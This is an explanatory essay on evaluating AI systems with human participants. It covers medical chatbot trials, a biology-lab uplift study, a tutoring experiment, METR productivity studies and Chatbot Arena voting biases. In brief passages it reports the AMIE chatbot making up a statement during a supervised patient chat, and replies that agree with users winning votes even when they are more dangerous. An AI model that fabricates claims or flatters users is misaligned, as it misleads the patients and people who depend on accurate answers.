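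Google has tested its medical system AMIE with actors in a series of increasingly realistic consultations. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared AMIE with primary care doctors on 149 cases. The actors chatted with both by text without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. The paper warns that this setting does not represent usual practice. Doctors normally see or at least hear their patients.

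Later studies partly removed that limitation. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors could upload skin photographs, ECGs and test results, which the researchers had taken from public datasets or made up. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) added a supervising physician and compared AMIE with less experienced doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked under the same restrictions.

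In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee et al., 2026), fifteen professional actors performed 100 cases over live video with AMIE and with ten primary care doctors. Other doctors rated AMIE at least as good as the ten at taking a history, diagnosing, planning treatment and examining the patient. The actors preferred how AMIE explained their condition, but felt that the doctors built better rapport. The doctors had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face to show, so their advantage in rapport might be larger in a normal video call.

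These are strong results about AMIE's ability to conduct a consultation. Unlike a vignette, an actor gives AMIE only part of the story at first, so AMIE has to ask for the rest. The actor can also misunderstand a question or answer it in unexpected words. Actors can describe what the conversation was like, which makes their ratings more informative than a simulator's.

Actors are easier to interview than real patients because they have rehearsed their symptoms from a script. A real patient may not remember when a pain began, or may be too frightened to mention it. Using actors also limits which illnesses researchers can study. Nagda and colleagues separated the physical signs actors can perform from those they can't, and excluded skin diseases, children, hospital patients and examinations that would invade the actor's privacy.

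The studies also don't record the actor's own decision. AMIE and the doctors wrote down their diagnoses and plans after each consultation, and evaluators scored those answers. This scoring therefore can't detect the kind of loss that occurred in the Oxford experiment after the chatbot replied. Asking actors to decide would not help, because they have learned the case in advance and are not ill.

Actors' and experts' ratings may not match those of patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that patients in a primary care clinic mostly rated their conversations with AMIE favourably, but tended to give lower ratings than the clinicians who judged the same consultations.

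## Trials judged by results in clinics, laboratories and classrooms

Some trials measure what happens outside the conversation, such as a laboratory test, a patient's recovery or an exam taken later without help. Studies with actors playing patients can't show whether a chatbot's advice would help a real patient, because the actors aren't ill. Real outcomes take more work to collect, so researchers often use a proxy outcome, an easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. Several of the trials below measured both, and the model usually looked better on the proxy.

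The users also differ. In most of the clinic studies they are health workers, who know what to ask and can examine the patient. Their results don't show whether the public would benefit.

### A second opinion for health workers in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a language model as a source of second opinions at two private clinics in the city of Kano. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, identify the model as GPT-4. The users were 21 community health workers with a three-year diploma that concentrates on outreach, prevention and basic care. Each visit had five steps:

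1. The health worker saw the patient and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. The model read the plan and commented on it, and the health worker then revised the plan or left it alone.
3. One of the clinic's physicians saw the same patient independently and decided on the real treatment, so the model's comments could not affect anyone's care.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them.
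5. The physician looked at all the results and rated the health worker's two plans without knowing which was the revised one.

Each patient has a plan from before the comments and one from after, so comparing the two plans measures the gain from assistance. The health workers nearly always said the comments had helped, and they changed the prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%.

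Three academic doctors with more training than the clinics' physicians also compared the plans for 59 of the patients. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of plans with each fault after the model's comments.

| Fault in the plan | Academic doctors, 59 patients | On-site physicians, same 59 patients | On-site physicians, 450 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | −15.8 | −3.6 | −0.9 |
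| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 | −1.8 |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 | −0.9 |

The academic doctors' ratings improved by more than chance would explain, but none of the on-site physicians' ratings did. In the larger group, the on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The margin of error rules out a reduction in that rate of more than about 4 percentage points. The physicians did find that plans leaving out a needed medicine became 2.5 percentage points less common, but useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

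The contrast within the 59 patients is less certain than it looks. Abaluck and colleagues picked them because the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. The physicians' figures are imprecise because there were so few cases, and the two groups gave similar estimates of long-term harm.

Laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan, were mixed. Health workers had planned unnecessary malaria tests (the patient had no symptoms or the result was negative) for 52% of patients, and the model's comments reduced this to 48%. But unnecessary tests rose from 7% to 11% of patients for urinary tract infection and from 8% to 13% for anaemia. The physicians' rates were 22% for malaria, 3% for urinary tract infection and 4% for anaemia.

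The comments led to 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, and one of each was positive. About 11% of the patients screened for anaemia had it, so 27 tests on randomly chosen patients would have found about three cases. Finding only one could easily be bad luck, but it gives no sign that the model was picking out the right patients. Across the three conditions, the share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment hardly changed.

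In one case the model gave sound advice, but the health worker's plan got worse. The model said to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient did turn out to have malaria.

### How a better note can leave the patient no better off

Suppose a health worker records a woman's headache and plans to give her a painkiller, but doesn't ask whether she is pregnant. The model reads the note and suggests adding a dose for the painkiller, a blood pressure check and a date for a return visit. Someone who reads the two plans will probably prefer the revised one, because it is fuller and fits the recorded symptoms better. A physician who has spoken to the woman knows she is pregnant and that the painkiller is unsafe for her, and may judge both plans equally bad.

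Researchers use notes as a proxy for the quality of a clinician's work because thorough clinicians tend to write thorough notes when they work alone. A model can improve the note without changing how well the clinician understands the patient, which makes the note a weaker proxy.

Missing information explains only part of the Nigerian result, though. Abaluck and colleagues ran the model again on the health workers' plans, this time with the symptoms the physicians had recorded. Its suggestions about tests moved somewhat closer to what the physicians had ordered, but its suggestions about medicines hardly changed. The model's original comments suggested almost four changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they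 were only slightly better than chance at picking good suggestions.

The academic doctors may still have been right. They had read the physician's notes and the test results as well as the health workers' plans, so they knew more than a reviewer usually does. A manual check suggested that most of the disagreement came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose plans the model had often changed. The academic doctors expected larger health gains from these changes. The on-site physicians may have underestimated the long-term risk, or they may have learned from talking to the patients that the patients were unlikely to keep taking the medicine.

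This study can't show which judges were right, because every patient received the physician's plan and not the health worker's. The on-site physicians' judgments are fallible too, since they failed to order tests for most of the patients with anaemia. But the study does show that whether the model is judged to have helped can depend on whether the judge has met the patient, which is a good reason to distrust any trial that relies only on reviews of notes.

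### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best-known favourable trial relied mainly on reviews of notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The users were clinical officers, who treat the full range of primary care patients after three years of training and a further year under supervision.

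AI Consult runs in the background while a clinical officer fills in the patient's record. Whenever the officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, the model checks what they have written so far. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but can still disagree.

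Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics in early 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

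This is a large benefit from a well-run comparison. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but random assignment and blind rating make it unlikely that its involvement produced the result. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

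The Nigerian study raises a more serious doubt about Korom's results, because Korom's raters never saw the patients either. The largest reduction in errors, 32%, was in history-taking and examination. Clinicians may have asked better questions because the tool pointed out gaps, or they may have written down more of what they already knew, and the records would look much the same in both cases.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data, so the calls neither confirm nor contradict the benefit in the records.

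### Following the patients for two weeks

A later trial in the same network made patients' health the main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants who didn't know the assignments phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment was classed as a failure if the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six family physicians, also unaware of the assignments, decided which reports counted as failures.

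Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with AI, but could plausibly have been anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the clinics' patients were unevenly divided between the two groups. The largest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group. If treatment failed more often at clinics like that one, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result that changes direction depending on the method of analysis is weak evidence of benefit.

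Clinicians' notes again improved with AI Consult. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were clearly more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this result in its headline and the lack of a significant change in patients' outcomes underneath. But the trial found almost no improvement in the specific decisions it checked, such as prescribing antibiotics for fever or diagnosing high blood pressure.

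None of this shows that AI Consult does nothing for patients. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to ask of any tool when most patients recover anyway. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two failure rates and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives about 10,800 patients in each group. The trial's planners multiplied their own figure by 1.5, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With that allowance, detecting the effect would take about 32,000 patients in total, more than three times as many as took part.

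Two weeks may also be too short. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital defect and started treatment. Without the tool, she says, the child would have gone home, and might well have seemed no worse 14 days later. A single case can't show how often this happens, but the trial's main outcome could miss benefits of this kind.

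### What differed between the clinics

All three African studies found better notes, but none found a clear benefit in a result that didn't depend on someone's judgment of the notes. The physicians in Kano and the raters in Nairobi were answering different questions, so their verdicts may conflict less than they seem to. The studies also differed in ways that could have made AI Consult more useful.

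One difference between the trials is the users' experience. Clinical officers in Nairobi were doing their normal job, while the health workers in Kano said that outside the study they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so many of these cases were beyond what they usually handle. People with less knowledge may have more to gain from the model, but they may also have more trouble choosing among its suggestions, because recognising a bad one takes some knowledge.

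Timing may also matter. The Nigerian health workers received comments on a finished plan, whereas AI Consult checked the record field by field, so a clinician could ask another question or order a test while the patient was still there. Penda had found in testing that when the model responded only as patients left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the next step and were reluctant to take it back.

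The evidence on training comes from the first Nairobi study. In the first month, clinicians were introduced to the tool but got little other encouragement to use it, and treatment errors were only 4% lower than in the comparison group, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach others and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. Over the following weeks, treatment errors were 13% lower than in the comparison group. Coaching is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but it isn't proven, because Penda also made the tool much faster during the first month and the margins of error for the two periods overlap.

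The later trial added no such incentives. When experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, they rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, in almost the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before. They may have kept habits they learned from it, which would make any advantage look smaller.

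No study varied the users, the timing and the outcome measure separately, so how much each contributed is unknown. A hospital that wants to copy the Nairobi result should assume it needs the workflow and coaching as well as the model.

### AMIE with real patients

Earlier studies tested Google's medical system AMIE with actors, but it has also interviewed real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, adults with an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the problem, checked its understanding with the patient and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the study's publication in October.

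Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that 114 patients enrolled and 98 completed both the chat and the appointment. A physician watched every chat by video call and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance. The supervisors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats, and noted one statement that AMIE, the chatbot, had made up. These results are reassuring about supervised use, but with no stops in about a hundred chats, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as 3%. Patients who use a chatbot at home also have nobody to correct it.

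Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis in the medical record. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the first three suggestions in 75%. A diagnosis that doctors reach after weeks of care is a much better standard than a scripted answer, but in this study it wasn't independent of AMIE, because the patient's doctor received the chat and AMIE's list before the appointment. If the doctor adopted a suggestion and no later test contradicted it, AMIE's list was scored against that suggestion. The 90% may therefore be somewhat too high.

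Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as the doctors' lists, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could use AMIE's work as well as their own examination, so this comparison doesn't show how either would have done alone.

Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no unassisted group against which to measure a gain. The study also provides little evidence about how people choose what kind of care to seek, because these patients had already booked an appointment and clinic staff had judged that they didn't need emergency care. It excluded mental health problems and pregnant patients. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. That study is randomised, so it could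 provide the missing comparison.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The results of laboratory work are hard to dispute because a sample either meets a standard or doesn't. They also matter for security because governments and AI companies worry that language models, which outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills.

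*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet, including videos and reference works, but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to a group, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

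The main outcome was completing a core set of three tasks. Although the models had scored highly on tests, only four of the 77 people with the models completed the set (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. The estimate is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder. On a more basic task, 69% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with the models also completed it about six days sooner.

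People with the models also got further in nearly all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Partial progress matters if people who get further would finish with more time, but much less if they would all get stuck at the same difficult step.

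The difference from written tests has at least two explanations. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language and include what the model needs to know, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Lay people have the same difficulty with medical chatbots. The second is that the models often gave incorrect information on one of the harder tasks, so people who used them started sooner without being right more often. Using the models more didn't predict success on the basic task, and 40% of the group never gave them a picture of their work.

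The trial is sound evidence that good test scores in mid-2025 greatly overstated what novices could do with the models in eight weeks. It does not show that current models are safe, because they are considerably stronger and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using the result to estimate the worst case.

### Practice and exams in a school

A pupil who hands in a correct solution may have learned nothing, whereas a patient benefits from a correct diagnosis whoever made it. The outcome that matters in a classroom is therefore how accurately pupils later solve problems without help.

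*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a teacher had reviewed a topic in mathematics, the pupils practised problems with their usual books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a version set up as a tutor. The tutor had solutions and advice from teachers, and instructions to give hints instead of the answer. The pupils then took an exam without any of these aids.

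During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI. If pupils without AI had averaged 30 out of 100 both times, the chatbot group would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the tutor group about 68 and 30.

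The ordinary chatbot left pupils worse off than having no chatbot, and the tutor's much larger advantage in practice disappeared once pupils worked alone. Judged by practice scores alone, both versions would have looked very successful. The experiment covered one school, one subject and a few sessions with an older model, so the 17% is not a general estimate of how chatbots affect learning. The comparison between the two versions is more informative because they used the same underlying model and differed in how they responded to pupils.

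AI Consult resembles the tutor in that clinicians write their own assessment before the model comments on it. During the first Nairobi study, the share of visits in which the model's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at 45–50% among those who couldn't. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool taught clinicians to avoid common mistakes, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. The study didn't test which explanation was right by having clinicians work without the tool afterwards, as the pupils did.

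## What users' ratings and votes measure

Asking users whether a chatbot helped them costs less than running a laboratory test, setting an exam or paying a doctor to judge the result. Users also know what they wanted, which an evaluator often has to guess. But to say how much a model helped, they have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and they have seen only what happened.

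Researchers and companies can ask users for a rating straight after a task, or survey them later and ask them to recall weeks or months of use. In a diary study, users write notes as they go, so they rely less on memory. On public leaderboards, people only pick the better of two replies, and millions of these votes determine the ranking.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR, which tests AI models independently of their developers, has made the most direct comparison of opinions with measured results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI.

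The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. After the experiment, they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the programmers would think it had taken 80.

The participants' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They could tell which tasks would take longer but not how much AI changed the time a task took, probably because they never did the same task both ways. Outside experts were even further off. Those in economics predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

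The programmers may also have been judging how much effort the work took instead of how fast they finished it. Some said that working with AI was less tiring, and most kept using the AI code editor. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting, checking the output or doing nothing visible. METR found only mixed evidence for this explanation.

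The slowdown applies to a narrow group of programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects typically had more than a million lines of code. The same tools might well have sped up someone starting a new project.

### Why METR's estimates changed

In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. A minus sign in the table means AI saved time.

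| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Better tools are the most likely reason for the change, and METR believes programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026. But both later ranges include the possibility of no effect, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase.

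The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. AI would probably have saved the most time for the missing people and on the missing tasks, so the true time saving is likely to be larger than the table shows. Some participants also worked on other things while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

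People may have some idea of where AI helps. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. METR's ranges are wide enough that this difference could be noise.

Surveys become more attractive as experiments get harder to run. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI, but when asked in three differently worded questions how much AI raised the value of their work, workers gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead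 of a week, even though the project didn't need one.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 experiment. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also include too many enthusiasts.

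AI companies use similar surveys to track how much their models speed up their own research. The Decoder reports that the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that the company's Mythos Preview model quadrupled their output, and that Anthropic thinks the real figure is somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that experiments can't, but it suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people who use the tools in their work.

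### Opinions from the laboratory and the clinic

When a survey is given can matter as much as how it is worded. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues asked participants in week 2 and again in week 8 how useful language models were. Over that time, participants who had the models became less convinced that they were helping, while those who had only the internet became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues think the models' users were reacting to the models' limitations and not just to difficult work.

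An evaluator who stopped after two weeks would have collected more favourable opinions from the same users. The later, less favourable opinions were not necessarily more accurate, since the trial's results are compatible with a modest benefit. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The Nigerian health workers nearly always said the model's comments had helped, but the physicians who saw the same patients found almost as many errors in the revised plans as in the originals. The health workers' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good.

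### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, is the best-known leaderboard based on votes. A visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and picks the better reply or declares a tie. Arena (formerly LMArena), the company that runs it, reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

Counting wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a score R and assumes that

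P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program then finds the scores that best fit all the votes. If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win 64% of the time. If B also leads model C by 100 points, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Voters would still prefer the lower-ranked model's reply in many cases, and neighbours on the leaderboard are often far less than 100 points apart.

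Voters choose between two chatbot replies, and one can win even if both are wrong or worse than a quick web search. A leaderboard based on these votes therefore can't estimate how much a model helps people compared with having no chatbot. At most, it could show which of two models helps more, and only if people vote for the reply that helps them more.

### What else people vote for

Voters also like long and well-formatted replies. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, responded by adding style to the calculation:

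log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + c × (difference in style)

The coefficient c measures how much voters favour a feature such as length, headings, bold text or lists. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their replies had the same style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later version of this analysis, reports a coefficient of 0.24 for length and 0.03 for headings.

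Votes also vary with tone. When Arena had a language model classify the tone of replies, very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral meant calm, factual and straightforward, which is how many people would want a doctor to explain a test result. Arena acknowledges that the very positive replies may also have been better answers. The correction for length has the same problem, because a reply may be longer because it asks about breathlessness, and the correction would then remove some of the credit for a helpful question.

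Agreement with the user is harder to correct for than length or emoji use, because it can't be counted. Someone who asks whether a sudden headache could be stress might well prefer the reply that agrees, and their vote would then favour the more dangerous answer.

### Choosing which version to enter

Companies can also improve their position by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found, from data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and say that their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

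Testing many versions raises the published score partly through luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that it disappears as new votes come in. An extra 11 points would raise a model's predicted win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%, so luck alone probably doesn't distort the ranking much.

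If the versions differ in style, the company can release the one that voters like best, and it will keep winning when fresh votes come in. LMArena counts this as a real improvement in the model, which is true if the aim is to please voters. Meta's Llama 4 entry had that aim. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The entry was also one of the models that lost the most ground when LMArena adjusted for style and tone.

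According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began in September 2025 to label a new model's scores as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes, and to remove people who vote in statistically odd patterns. In May 2026 it corrected for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats, where people favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena's newer leaderboard for AI agents uses people's stated preferences along with behaviour such as repeated requests, corrections and file downloads. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes how Scale AI's rival leaderboard corrects for reply length, formatting and loading time.

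The rules on private testing have changed less. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, says Arena will remove a model if the released version differs from the one it tested before release. Companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

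### What an answer key leaves out

Users' opinions contain information that no answer key has. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients to keep four-week diaries of how they used language models during their care, then interviewed them. The patients used the models to understand medical terms, prepare for conversations with their doctors, and weigh the doctors' recommendations. They also used them for company and emotional support.

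A test that scores only the diagnosis or the choice of care would miss nearly all of this. A patient who understands a hospital letter for the first time has benefited, and is well placed to report it. But the study had no comparison group, and patients can misread a letter and still feel that they understand it. The diaries are therefore good evidence of what people want from a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of how well the chatbot provides it.

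Trust is another thing only users can report, but it depends on more than the model. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to read either a standard disclaimer or one of four sets of cards about the risks of language models. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of their causes. Everyone then viewed the same five scripted health conversations.

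People who had read the cards trusted the models 0.45 standard deviations less, and the health-specific cards lowered trust further. The replies were identical, so the same chatbot could get quite different trust ratings depending on what users had read beforehand. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model. Those who knew more about AI were more confident with the cards than with the disclaimer alone, but the researchers measured that knowledge with only two questions.

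Without the cards, the people who understood language models least were the ones who trusted them most and felt surest about when to rely on them. A high average rating may therefore come partly from the users who are least able to notice mistakes. The experiment didn't test whether people made the right decisions about when to rely on a model, so it can't show whether trusting models less would have protected them.

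### Claims that ratings can support

Ratings are the best evidence of the user's own experience, such as whether a reply was clear, the work felt easier, or the user would return to the chatbot. This experience matters because people ignore advice they can't follow and stop using tools they dislike. Votes can also show which of two models people prefer for a task like writing a wedding speech, where the person asking is a good judge of the result.

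People usually ask for medical advice because they lack the knowledge they would need to judge the answer. Arena has had a separate ranking for medicine and healthcare since November 2025. A hospital could use this ranking to find a model whose replies people like, but the hospital would not learn from it whether patients who used that model would go to the emergency department when they should.

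## Evaluation designs that include people

Researchers can compare people who use a chatbot with people who don't at several levels of realism, from exam questions on a screen to patients whose health the researchers follow for weeks. The more realistic designs usually cost more and expose people to more risk, so it makes sense to begin with the less realistic ones and stop if the chatbot does badly.

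### Five designs in order of realism

The fourth column of the table shows which part of extrapolation, the inference from a test to real life, each design tests.

| Design | Who takes part | What researchers compare | Step it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions turned into conversations | Online workers | Answers from people alone, the model alone, and people with the model | From the model's answers to its users' answers | Whether people can describe a problem that nobody has written out for them |
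| Written cases with a control group | Lay people who imagine being ill | Choice of care with the chatbot and with usual sources | From the model's advice to users' decisions | Real symptoms, fear, and whether people act on their choice |
| People's own problems under supervision | Patients, while a clinician watches | The chatbot's suggestions and a later diagnosis; with a control group, also patients' decisions | From invented cases to real ones | Use without supervision |
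| Staged release with randomised access | Ordinary users of a product | Decisions of people who have been offered the chatbot and people who have not | From study conditions to everyday use | Effects that take longer to appear than the release lasts |
| Trials with real outcomes | Patients, or health workers and their patients | Recovery, missed diagnoses and harm, with and without the chatbot | From decisions to health | Other places, later versions and very rare harms |

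A more realistic study is not always better for measuring the gain from assistance. The Oxford experiment could measure a gain using invented cases, while the Boston study of Google's AMIE could not because it had no control group, even though its patients were real.

The Boston study shows how to let patients use an unproven chatbot such as AMIE. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, the supervising physicians had instructions to stop a chat if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or someone else, if the chat caused serious distress, if clinical harm was possible, or if the patient asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment until they had read every transcript. The physicians also corrected AMIE's mistakes after each chat, which protects patients but means that patients' later decisions no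 longer depend on AMIE alone.

A staged release, in which some users get a product before others, can be used to measure the product's effects. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI affects human performance. One pointed out that companies often release new products this way because they can't serve everyone at once, which creates a comparison group at little extra cost. If the company picks the first users by lottery, the release is a randomised experiment. If it starts with paying customers or one region, the groups may differ in ways besides access to the product.

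When people can choose whether to use a chatbot, researchers have to compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't, because those who choose to use it may be more worried or better with technology than those who don't. Including people who never used the chatbot makes its effect look smaller. If 30% of the people with access use it, and it raises their rate of correct decisions by 10 percentage points, the difference between the groups is only 3 points.

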